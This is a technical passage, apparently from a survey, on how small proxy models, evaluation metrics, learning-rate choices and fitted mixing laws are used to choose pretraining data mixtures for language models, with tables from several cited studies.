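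Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of raising the ratio, one of which was to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects (out of 57) with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though fewer questions remained. They suspected that low ratios partly reflect faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

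Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints slightly raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks, from 68.9% to 71.3% with 60-million-parameter models as proxies. On most individual benchmarks, decision accuracy changed by a point or less.

The biggest gains came from replacing each benchmark's usual score with *bits per byte*. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the earlier example, the medium model gives the seven-byte word "mercury" a probability of 0.24, or 2.06 bits, so its score is 2.06/7 ≈ 0.29. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

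| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

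These figures are for 150-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by comparing small and large models on the same score, so the last column shows how well the proxies predict which corpus gives fewer bits per byte at the larger size. The DataDecide results on mathematics show that this can be easy to predict even when predictions of the number of solved problems are close to chance.

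### When equal loss means unequal ability

Loss is much steadier than accuracy, and measuring it on ordinary text instead of running benchmarks works well for comparing model designs. Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and training settings differ. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). It applies only to models trained on the same data, so a data team can't rely on it to compare datasets.

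Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, had found that a simple formula links a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another:

L_test = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

Each E is the lowest loss that models trained on a given corpus can reach on that text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve relating the two losses. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what shifts this curve. Changing the pretraining corpus shifted it a lot, while changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once or the optimizer settings had almost no effect. Even replacing the transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, a quite different design, shifted the curve only slightly.

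The table shows three of their transformer models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Validation loss is the average over held-out text from five corpora, and the other columns show the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

| Pretraining corpus | Validation loss | Average of five benchmarks | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
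| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.18 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same validation loss, but FineWeb-Edu scores much higher on MMLU's academic questions, and C4 scores higher on PIQA's everyday ones. The Pile model has the best validation loss but does worse than FineWeb-Edu on the benchmarks. The gap in average score between FineWeb-Edu and C4 depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Without MMLU, it shrinks from 0.74 to 0.16.

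Equal averages can hide such differences because each subject makes up only a small part of ordinary text. Suppose 2% of the validation text is mathematics. A corpus that lowers the loss on mathematics by 1.0 and raises it on everything else by 0.02 leaves the average almost unchanged, even though the model has become much better at mathematics.

The link is weaker still among models from different developers. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on web text and compared the order with their scores on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Loss had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark scores, compared with 0.81 for a combination of measures taken from worked solutions. The models were also trained differently after pretraining, so pretraining data can't explain all of the mismatch.

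A team could instead fit a separate curve from loss to accuracy for each benchmark, but many benchmarks don't follow a usable one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). As the loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

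The 39% applies to one set of experiments and could easily differ in another. CommonsenseQA was irregular in that study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, which offered more answer choices per question. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one in the study with a wider range. Each team therefore has to check the curve in its own setup.

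### Jumps that come from the metric

Some of the sudden jumps may come from how researchers score answers, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all n tokens are right. If we treat the tokens as independent, which is a good enough approximation here, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ.

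If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from five to three to one. On a test with 100 questions, the model would probably score zero at first and then appear to gain the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Accuracy on four-digit addition rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored better than chance. The researchers also examined abilities on the BIG-Bench tests that others had labelled emergent, meaning absent in small models and present in large ones. More than 92% of these appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice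 accuracy. This could be partly because both metrics are common, but for one family of models the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to a score based on probabilities.

A later analysis by Sun and Wang, described in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across several thousand public models. The number of models and benchmarks makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the models differ in their data and training. If each model family's performance jumped at a different size, the pooled trend would still look gradual.

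Success can be hard to forecast even when the underlying measure changes smoothly. A working program needs every token to be right, so if each token is independently right with probability p, an n-token program works with probability pⁿ. For a 100-token program, raising p from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 5% to 37%. A forecast of p that is off by only 0.02 could therefore fail to predict a useful ability.

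The metric also doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some persist when researchers score probabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues traced others to random differences between training runs. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every run scored close to zero because the model failed to answer in the required format. Above 20%, every run scored about chance or better.

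At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. The same split appeared in the loss on MMLU answers but not in the loss on the training text. Resetting a few layers is a limited stand-in for pretraining from scratch, but if full runs behave the same way, a single proxy run near a point where results split like this could make a corpus look useless or good depending on the random seed. Averaging a few seeds could give a score between the two groups that no individual run would produce.

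## Setting the size and learning rate of the proxy models

Even a good metric can rank recipes wrongly if the proxy models are too small or badly trained. A team therefore has to choose the proxies' parameter count and training settings.

### How small a proxy can be

Mixing methods have used proxies with 1 million to about 400 million parameters. To find the smallest useful size, Olmix (Chen et al.) compared proxies with 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters to 1-billion-parameter targets trained on the same mixtures. The mixtures combined 24 topics from DCLM's web pages in different proportions. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and its score was the average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks.

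The rank correlation between proxy and target was about 0.9 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the proxies put about 86% and 77% of pairs in the right order, respectively. The team chose 30 million parameters, although a 15-million-parameter run takes only a quarter of the compute.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used "1M" proxies to predict the order of 64 models with 1 billion parameters and reached a rank correlation of 0.97. Chen and colleagues looked at its published code and found that the "1M" model had closer to 15 million parameters, so this result may not contradict the poor one at 1 million.

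The difference arises because Liu and colleagues leave the vocabulary table out of their model sizes, while the Olmix sizes include it. This table stores a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and in a tiny model it holds most of the parameters. The figures below count one vocabulary table per model and use the common estimate of 12 × width² parameters per layer, where width is how many numbers represent each token.

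| Model | Width | Layers | Parameters in the vocabulary table | Parameters in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmix 1M | 16 | 4 | 1.6 million | 0.01 million |
| Olmix 15M | 128 | 8 | 12.8 million | 1.6 million |
| RegMix "1M" | 256 | 2 | 12.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Olmix 30M | 256 | 4 | 25.7 million | 3.1 million |
| Olmix 60M | 384 | 8 | 38.5 million | 14.2 million |

RegMix's "1M" model is almost exactly the size of Olmix's 15M model, so the two results agree. The model that failed was far smaller, with about 12,000 parameters outside the vocabulary table.

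A minimum of 15 million parameters may not be enough for other comparisons, because the Olmix mixtures all drew on one web corpus and the test used the same smooth metric at both sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) also found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that small and large models generally respond similarly to a change of training data, but the strength of the relationship depends on the text or task used for testing.

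### One learning rate for every recipe

Developers also have to choose training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates to its parameters) and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero). Researchers usually use the same settings for every recipe. *RegMix-D* (2026), for example, uses a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for all its mixtures.

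Wang and colleagues argue against training all the proxy models with the same settings for the sake of fairness. The training team will later tune the target run, so the proxies should show how well each data recipe does with its own best settings. Sharing one setting favours the recipes that happen to suit it.

To test this, the researchers compared 23 recipes in more than 20,000 training runs. Ten recipes were mixtures of domains from the Pile. Six combined web pages that resemble Wikipedia with pages that resemble it less, in different proportions. Four were versions of DCLM with stricter filters for repetitive pages, and the other three were C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM itself. The models came from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) and had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. They tuned the target model separately for each recipe, searching over six learning rates, four batch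 sizes and three levels of weight decay.

A slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two pretraining corpora, DCLM and a more strictly filtered version of it. DCLM's filter drops a page if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10% of its characters. The stricter version lowers that limit to 3% and also tightens the limits for sequences of five to nine words. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model was trained on each corpus at two similar, commonly used learning rates. DCLM gave the better validation loss and the better average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

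Larger models can show the same problem. When Wang and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on the six recipes with different shares of Wikipedia-like pages, the recipes with more of these pages needed higher learning rates. A 70:30 blend looked best at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, but when each recipe was trained at its own best rate, the 70:30 blend's loss was more than 0.05 higher than an even blend's.

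Other work suggests that the best learning rate depends little on the data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a single rule for all data recipes, which *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) gives as

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the best rate falls to about 39% of its former value, whatever the text. The experiments in *OptiSelect* (2026) point the same way. For each of seven optimizers (methods of turning gradients into adjustments), a 124-million-parameter model had the same best learning rate on ordinary data as on data selected during training.

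These results are compatible with the reversals. The *OptiSelect* comparison included only four learning rates, so it could have missed a small shift in the best one. Even if a rule comes close to the best rate for every recipe, the remaining errors can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two recipes with nearly equal losses.

### Why the order can flip

A single training step is enough to show how the learning rate can change the order. The *gradient* of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the parameters θ against the gradient of the training loss, ∇ℓ, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

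θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ

Wang and colleagues approximate the effect on the validation loss with a second-order Taylor expansion:

change in validation loss ≈ −ηg + ½η²c

where g = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and c = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ.

The first term depends on the *alignment* g, the dot product of the training gradient and the validation gradient. The alignment is large if the parameter changes that reduce the loss fastest on the training text also reduce it on the validation text.

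The second term depends on the *curvature* c. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. If c is positive, the slope flattens along the direction of the step, and if the step is too long, it passes the lowest point and the loss starts to rise again.

Suppose a recipe with many academic papers has g = 1.0 and c = 20, and one with many forum posts has g = 0.8 and c = 8.

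| Learning rate | Change in loss with papers | Change in loss with forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 + 0.001 = −0.0090 | −0.008 + 0.0004 = −0.0076 |
| 0.05 | −0.050 + 0.025 = −0.0250 | −0.040 + 0.010 = −0.0300 |

Papers are better at the lower learning rate because their alignment is higher. At the higher rate, forum posts are better because the papers' higher curvature outweighs their advantage in alignment. The order changes at η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.8) / (20 − 8) ≈ 0.033.

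In practice, each training step estimates the training gradient from a batch of n examples, which makes the step noisy. On average, the noise adds tr(HΣ)/n to c, where Σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This noise can differ between recipes, so it can also change their ranking when the learning rate is high.

### Training with a very small learning rate

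Halving the learning rate halves the alignment term but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. At a low enough rate, only the alignment term affects the ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

They also derive an approximate upper limit:

η ≤ Δg / (λ × (G² + σ²/n))

Here Δg is the smallest difference in alignment between any two recipes, λ is the greatest curvature of the validation loss in any direction, G² is the largest squared length of a recipe's gradient, and σ² is the largest gradient variance. The more alike two recipes are, the lower the rate must be to separate them. The researchers could estimate the limit in minutes from briefly trained proxies. The rate can't be arbitrarily low, though, because in 32-bit arithmetic an adjustment much below 10⁻⁷ leaves a parameter close to 1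 unchanged.

The expansion explains why the order changes, but it doesn't show that the order at a low rate is right, and in the example above it is wrong. The best learning rate for a single step is g/c, which lowers the loss by g²/(2c). The reduction is 0.025 for papers and 0.040 for forum posts, so a team that tuned the rate for each recipe should choose forum posts, but a comparison at a very low rate would rank papers first. The main evidence for low rates is therefore how well they work in experiments.

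Very low learning rates worked well. With conventional learning rates (3 × 10⁻⁴ for the GPT-2 and OPT proxies and 10⁻³ for Pythia), the rank correlation with a tuned 774-million-parameter GPT-2 target was below 0.75. With rates below 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92 for all three families. In the main comparison, between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 proxy and tuned 1-billion-parameter Pythia targets, a very low rate raised the correlation above 0.95. By the same normal approximation as before, a rise from 0.75 to 0.95 raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from about 78% to 90%.

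At low learning rates, the other settings mattered much less. The correlation stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for a thousandfold range of weight decay. In a smaller test with 14 recipes, it stayed above 0.85 as training increased from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Rankings also varied less between random seeds and settled early. A 70-million-parameter proxy reached a correlation above 0.95 after 27% of its training steps, so a team could save compute by stopping early.

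Wang and colleagues also checked whether alignment was responsible. For every recipe, they summed the alignment over the first 2,000 training steps. At low learning rates, the totals for small and large GPT-2 models had a correlation above 0.98. Even at higher rates, the small model's totals had a correlation of about 0.88 with the ranking of the tuned large models, while its loss had a correlation below 0.4. This suggests that the useful information was still present at higher rates but the final loss no longer reflected it.

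### A proof for a simpler model

The researchers also prove that low rates give the right order for *random-feature models*, which are much simpler than language models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights that never change, so training adjusts only the second layer. The output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ θᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

where m is the width of the network, the uᵢ are the fixed random weights, σ is a fixed function and the θᵢ are the weights that training adjusts.

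Suppose two datasets lead to different validation losses in the ideal case of an infinitely wide, fully trained network. According to the theorem, a network that is wide enough and trains for enough steps T will, on average, put the two datasets in that ideal order if its learning rate lies in the range

k/T ≤ η ≤ η_max

where k is a constant and the upper limit can depend on the width and batch size. The proof shows that greater width and longer training bring each dataset's expected loss closer to its ideal value, while a low learning rate limits the effect of noise. Once both losses are within a third of the gap between the ideal values, their order cannot be wrong.

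The theorem assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, that both datasets cover the whole range of possible inputs, and that an infinitely wide network could represent the correct outputs exactly. It also assumes that no features are redundant and that, with enough width and training, tuning for the lowest validation loss leads the network to fit the training data exactly.

Language data doesn't meet all these conditions. The same passage can continue in many ways, and a recipe that contains no code doesn't cover that domain. Language models also learn features during training, whereas the random-feature network's features stay fixed.

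The theorem's lower limit on the learning rate is also a problem, because a network with a lower rate needs more steps to satisfy it. The language-model proxies used much lower rates without training for longer, so they may have been too far from fully trained for the theorem to apply, even if its other assumptions had held.

### What barely trained models can miss

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates make learning too slow for normal training, so the proxies are poor language models. Their losses mostly reflect what a model learns early. They might not show the benefits of a recipe that helps late in training or teaches a skill the proxies never acquire. Low rates did improve the rankings on nearly all individual Pile domains and benchmarks, but the five benchmarks tested common sense and basic science, not programming or advanced mathematics.

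The choice of validation text also matters a lot, because alignment measures how useful a recipe is for that text. In the experiment with Wikipedia-like pages, the even blend may have performed best partly because the validation text was the Pile, which contains little Wikipedia. A team with different goals would need different validation text, and might find that a different recipe performs best.

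The evidence also covers only a modest change of scale. Going from 125 million to 1 billion parameters at a fixed number of tokens per parameter takes about 64 times as much compute, far less than the increase from proxy to target for Olmo 3. All the runs trained on their data only once, so the experiments don't show whether low learning rates help when the target repeats scarce text.

Even so, the results give reason to be cautious about high correlations from experiments without separate tuning. Chen and colleagues used the same standard peak learning rate, 0.0018, for their 1-billion-parameter targets. Their proxies predicted the targets' order under shared settings, with a correlation of about 0.9, but tuning each target could change that order. DataDecide set the learning rate by model size and not by corpus, so the same caution applies to its 80% decision accuracy.

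A team could instead tune the proxies separately for each recipe. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs need little compute. If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, a single 1-billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters. Trying 16 settings for each of 23 recipes at that smaller size would take 368 runs, or about 36% of the compute for one 1-billion-parameter run. For a swarm of 512 mixtures, the same search would take 8,192 runs, or as much compute as eight 1-billion-parameter runs.

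## Fitting a formula that links the mixture to the loss

A team can predict the loss for mixtures it has not tried by fitting a *mixing law*, a formula that calculates the loss from each domain's share of the data. The team estimates the formula's constants from a few dozen proxy runs.

### The exponential law

In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of two domains, code from GitHub and general web pages. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on one domain, the logarithm of the rest was linear in that domain's share, so the loss falls exponentially as the share grows. A power law, the usual choice for scaling curves, goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, but a model that has never trained on code still has a finite loss on it.

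For any number of domains, the formula is

L_i(p) = c_i + k_i × exp(Σ_j t_ij p_j)

L_i is the loss on held-out text from domain i, and p_j is the share of training tokens that come from domain j. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove at a given model size and length of training, and k_i scales the rest. The constant t_ij describes how training on text from domain j affects the loss on domain i, with negative values lowering the loss and positive values raising it.

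Suppose a model trains on code and web pages, with p as the share of code, and the fitted formulas are

code loss = 1.0 + 0.4 × exp(−6p)

web loss = 2.5 + 0.5 × exp(0.8p)

| Share of code | Code loss | Web loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.400 | 3.000 | 2.200 |
| 10% | 1.220 | 3.042 | 2.131 |
| 26% | 1.084 | 3.116 | 2.100 |
| 50% | 1.020 | 3.246 | 2.133 |
| 100% | 1.001 | 3.613 | 2.307 |

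The first few percent of code lower the code loss a lot and barely raise the web loss. Later additions lower the code loss less and raise the web loss more. The average is lowest where the two effects cancel, at 2.4 × exp(−6p) = 0.4 × exp(0.8p), which gives p = ln 6 / 6.8 ≈ 0.26. The best share of code depends on how much weight the team gives each domain. If code counted for 80% of the average, the best share would be 47%, and if it counted for 20%, 6%.

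The sign of a single t value can be misleading, because more code always means fewer web pages. A team could equally write the web loss as 2.5 + 1.11 × exp(−0.8(1 − p)), where 1 − p is the share of web pages. Code seems to hurt in the first version and web pages seem to help in the second, but both give the same losses. Only the differences between t values for the same held-out domain matter, so replacing text from domain l with text from domain j lowers the loss on domain i if t_ij is less than t_il.

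On five broad domains of the Pile, Ye and colleagues found that most domains had little effect on each other, and the loss on each depended mainly on its own share of the mixture. But dialogue improved performance on web text, and code and mathematics hurt performance on prose.

Ye and colleagues chose the formula from four candidates, which they fitted to 24 mixtures of code, web pages and books and tested on eight others. The exponential law they chose had an average error of 0.037 on code, 0.008 on web pages and 0.007 on books. Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses gave errors of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.13. A formula with a separate exponential for each training domain did about as well but needed more constants. They point out that many formulas would work, because each domain's share of the mixture only ranges from 0 to 1 and predicting an untried mixture mostly means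 interpolating between tried ones. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the true relationship is exponential.

### Extrapolating to a larger run

Fitting the law directly at the target scale would take dozens of large runs. Ye and colleagues instead used small runs to predict the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They extrapolated the loss of each mixture separately, because the ranking of the mixtures changed somewhat with model size and training length.

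They first chose which mixtures to train on. They generated candidates by repeatedly halving each domain's share, starting from the largest its supply allowed. They then trained a 70-million-parameter model on each of 40 candidates and kept the 20 that, when used to fit the formula, best predicted the losses of all 40.

On each of these 20 mixtures, they trained models with 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters for 30,000 steps of a million tokens each. The learning rate followed a schedule designed for 100,000 steps, so each run resembled the beginning of a longer one. They fitted the loss curve of every run with

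L(S) = E₁ + B / S^β

where S is the number of steps, and used it to predict the loss at 100,000 steps. This gave four predicted losses per mixture, one for each model size. They fitted these with a second curve,

L(N) = E₂ + A / N^α

and extended it to 1 billion parameters. Finally, they fitted the exponential law to the 20 predicted losses and searched it for the best mixture.

Each stage adds error. In separate tests, predicting the loss at 100,000 steps from the first 30,000 gave an average error of 0.02. Predicting the loss of the 410-million-parameter model from the three smaller ones gave an error of only 0.003, though the step from there to 1 billion parameters is larger. The final predictions for the 1-billion-parameter models were too low, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the first two curves. If this error varies between mixtures, it can change the chosen shares by a large amount.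 In the invented example, any share of code from 13% to 44% gives an average loss within 0.02 of the best.

The training text was RedPajama, a public corpus with seven domains, and the test text was the Pile. A model trained on the chosen mixture needed only 73% of the steps to reach the final loss of a model trained on RedPajama's default shares. Ye and colleagues estimate that the default model would have needed 48% more steps to match the new model's final loss. The new mixture cut Common Crawl web pages from 67% to 12.5% and raised arXiv papers from 2.5% to 25%. Some of the gain probably came from matching the Pile, which contains many academic papers and which the default shares weren't designed to fit. But the mixture also beat one from DoGE, a method that adjusts shares using gradients, even when DoGE's mixture was optimized for the Pile too.

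By the 6ND estimate, the 80 small runs took about 5.7 times as much compute as the run they were meant to predict. That is much less than training on all 20 mixtures at full scale, but the procedure only saves compute overall if the target run is far larger. Ye and colleagues expect that longer extrapolations could reduce this compute to between a fiftieth and a fifth of the target run's. The only evidence for this comes from separate tests of the two curves, in which one predicted losses for 6 times as many steps and the other for models about 70 times larger.

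### Laws that include the scale of the run

The exponential law applies to one model size and one length of training. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, proposed a law that also includes the number of training steps:

L_i = (A_i / p_i^α_i) × (B_i / S^β_i + C_i)

The second factor is an ordinary training curve, and the first scales it up or down according to the domain's share. The law has five constants per domain, or effectively four, since A_i only rescales B_i and C_i. It needs so few because it uses only the domain's own share. If web pages stay at 40% of the mixture, it predicts the same loss on web pages whether the other 60% is code or novels.

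Ge and colleagues report an average error below 0.2%, but the test was easy. They recorded the losses of 280-million-parameter models every 5 billion tokens, fitted the law to all the results except the last, and predicted the last one. They were therefore extrapolating only from about 95 billion tokens to 100 billion.

They also fitted the law to four mixtures and used it to predict the losses for two others, which is closer to what a team needs. The average R² was 0.97 on the Pile and 0.99 on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, but only 0.79 on the Pile domain where the predictions were worst. These figures are also inflated because each R² covers a whole training run, where most of the variation is the normal fall in loss. A law could predict that fall well without distinguishing between two mixtures. The law did correctly predict which of the two mixtures would end with the lower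 loss.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include model size, tokens and all the shares in a single formula. Their *additive law* is

L = E + 1 / (Σ_j C_j p_j^γ_j) + A / N^α + B / D^β

The last two terms represent the usual gains from more parameters N and more tokens D. The second term shrinks as the shares of useful domains grow, and each domain has its own constants C_j and γ_j. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale.

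Their *joint law* also lets the mixture affect how much the model gains from scale. It replaces the constants A and B with

A(p) = (Σ_j C_j^A p_j)^(γ^A) and B(p) = (Σ_j C_j^B p_j)^(γ^B)

where the superscripts are labels for separate sets of constants. The best mixture can then change with scale, but there are more constants to estimate.

| Law | Inputs | Constants per held-out domain, with M training domains | With seven domains |
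|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | All shares | M + 2 | 9 |
| BiMix | The domain's own share, training steps | 5 | 5 |
| Additive | All shares, parameters, tokens | 2M + 5 | 19 |
| Joint | All shares, parameters, tokens | 4M + 5 | 33 |

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from SlimPajama's seven domains. They then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on new mixtures. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law, or about 0.03 for a loss of 2.2.

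The joint law had the lower average error, but the additive law was more accurate in five of the seven domains, with an error of 0.31% on C4 web pages. The difference in averages comes mainly from Wikipedia, where the joint law's error was 2.09% and the additive law's was 4.45%. On GitHub, the joint law's error was 2.51% and the additive law's was 1.17%.

The exponents α and β stay fixed in both laws. Letting them vary with the mixture reduced the average error on language only slightly, to 1.21%, and made predictions a little worse for models trained on both text and images. Fixed exponents may still be a simplification. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), a theoretical study of regression on two datasets, the exponent can depend on how fast one dataset grows relative to the other and on how their statistical structure differs.

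To test whether the laws lead to better models, Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each. The first used SlimPajama's default shares, and the second used equal shares. The third used the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss across the seven domains, and the fourth used the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small collection of high-quality text for training assistants. The models scored 52, 53, 56 and 58 respectively on CORE, a group of benchmark tasks, and 25, 30, 32 and 37 on MMLU. On both, the two mixtures chosen using the laws scored higher than the default shares, and minimising the predicted loss on OpenHermes gave better results than minimising the average across domains. Scores on several other benchmarks, including PIQA and ARC Easy, hardly changed.

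About 10 mixtures were enough to fit the laws for four domains, and about 20 for six or eight. The main experiment used far more runs, which together took about four times as much compute as a single 7-billion-parameter run. Other methods save compute by making a stronger assumption. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes two, MixMin and Mixtures of Data Experts, which train one model per domain. They assume that a weighted combination of these models' predictions approximates the predictions of a model trained on the mixture.

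### Why such different formulas fit

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theory of how the shares affect the loss. They treat each domain as a long list of skills whose frequencies follow a power law, from very common to very rare. All domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model has capacity for only a limited number of skills and learns those that lower its training loss the most. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills lower that loss by more, so the model learns more of them and fewer rare skills from other domains.

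In the simplest case, two domains have equally important skills, and the loss from the unlearned skills in domain i is 1/x_i, where x_i is the room in the model used for that domain and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Minimising the training loss p₁/x₁ + p₂/x₂ makes each x_i proportional to the square root of the domain's data share, p_i. With equal shares, each domain gets half the room and has a loss of 2. With 80% code and 20% web pages, code gets two thirds of the room, so its loss falls to 1.5 and the web loss rises to 3. Each loss changes smoothly with the shares and also depends on the other domain. The exponential and additive laws can approximate these curves, although neither follows exactly from the theory.

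If this competition for room were the whole story, the best training mixture would simply match the importance of each domain in the final score. In practice it often doesn't. Dai and Zheng explain the difference with a second effect, noise from seeing too few examples:

L_i ≈ c_i × x_i^(−b_i) + A_i / (D p_i)^a_i + E_i

The first term is the loss from unlearned skills, and E_i is the irreducible loss. The middle term shrinks as the model trains on more tokens from the domain (D × p_i). It shrinks more slowly for domains that are harder to learn, so these should get a larger share of the mixture than they would based on importance alone.

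Dai and Zheng tested this formula on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. They fitted it to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest. The average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, 3.0% for BiMix and 7.0% for the exponential law. The last two percentages are doubtful because the exponential law did much better than BiMix on absolute rather than relative error (0.059 against 0.144). Swapping the two percentages would make them fit the pattern of the other methods. The comparison therefore supports the new formula but doesn't settle whether BiMix or the exponential law is better.

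### Good formulas with badly estimated constants

A formula of the right shape can still lead to a bad mixture if its constants are wrong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, showed that several methods for choosing mixtures rely on a mixing law even if their developers never wrote one down. DoReMi, DoGE and a similar method called Skill-It all adjust the shares during a training run. Their rules for doing this amount to a linear law for each stretch of training:

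next loss on domain i = current loss on domain i − Σ_j A_ij p_j

Here A_ij is how much text from domain j lowers the loss on domain i during that stretch.

The researchers tested the linear and exponential laws on 160-million-parameter models and six sets of domains from SlimPajama. Three sets had two domains, two had three domains, and one had all seven. Both laws fitted well, with an average R² of 0.991 for the exponential law and 0.947 for the linear one.

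The problem was how DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It set the A values. None of them fits these values to the effects of different shares in the current run. DoReMi, for example, uses the gap between the current loss and a reference model's loss, which in effect assumes that text from one domain doesn't affect the loss on any other. Chen and colleagues estimated the actual values by trying different shares from the same point in training, and the methods' values were often far off. Methods with more accurate values tended to produce better mixtures, although the relationship was moderate (R² of 0.49).

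The baseline was a mixture with equal shares, which needs no extra runs. The table shows the difference in average perplexity between each method and this baseline when the method could use up to ten full-length runs to choose a mixture. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Sets on which it beat equal shares | Change in perplexity with all seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | 4 of 6 | +1.64 |
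| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +0.70 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.24 |

The exponential law's constants are fitted to training runs, so they are wrong only to the extent that the runs are too few, too short or too noisy. With seven domains, the law has nine constants for each held-out domain, and the researchers had only ten runs to estimate them from. Chen and colleagues suspect that more runs would have helped.

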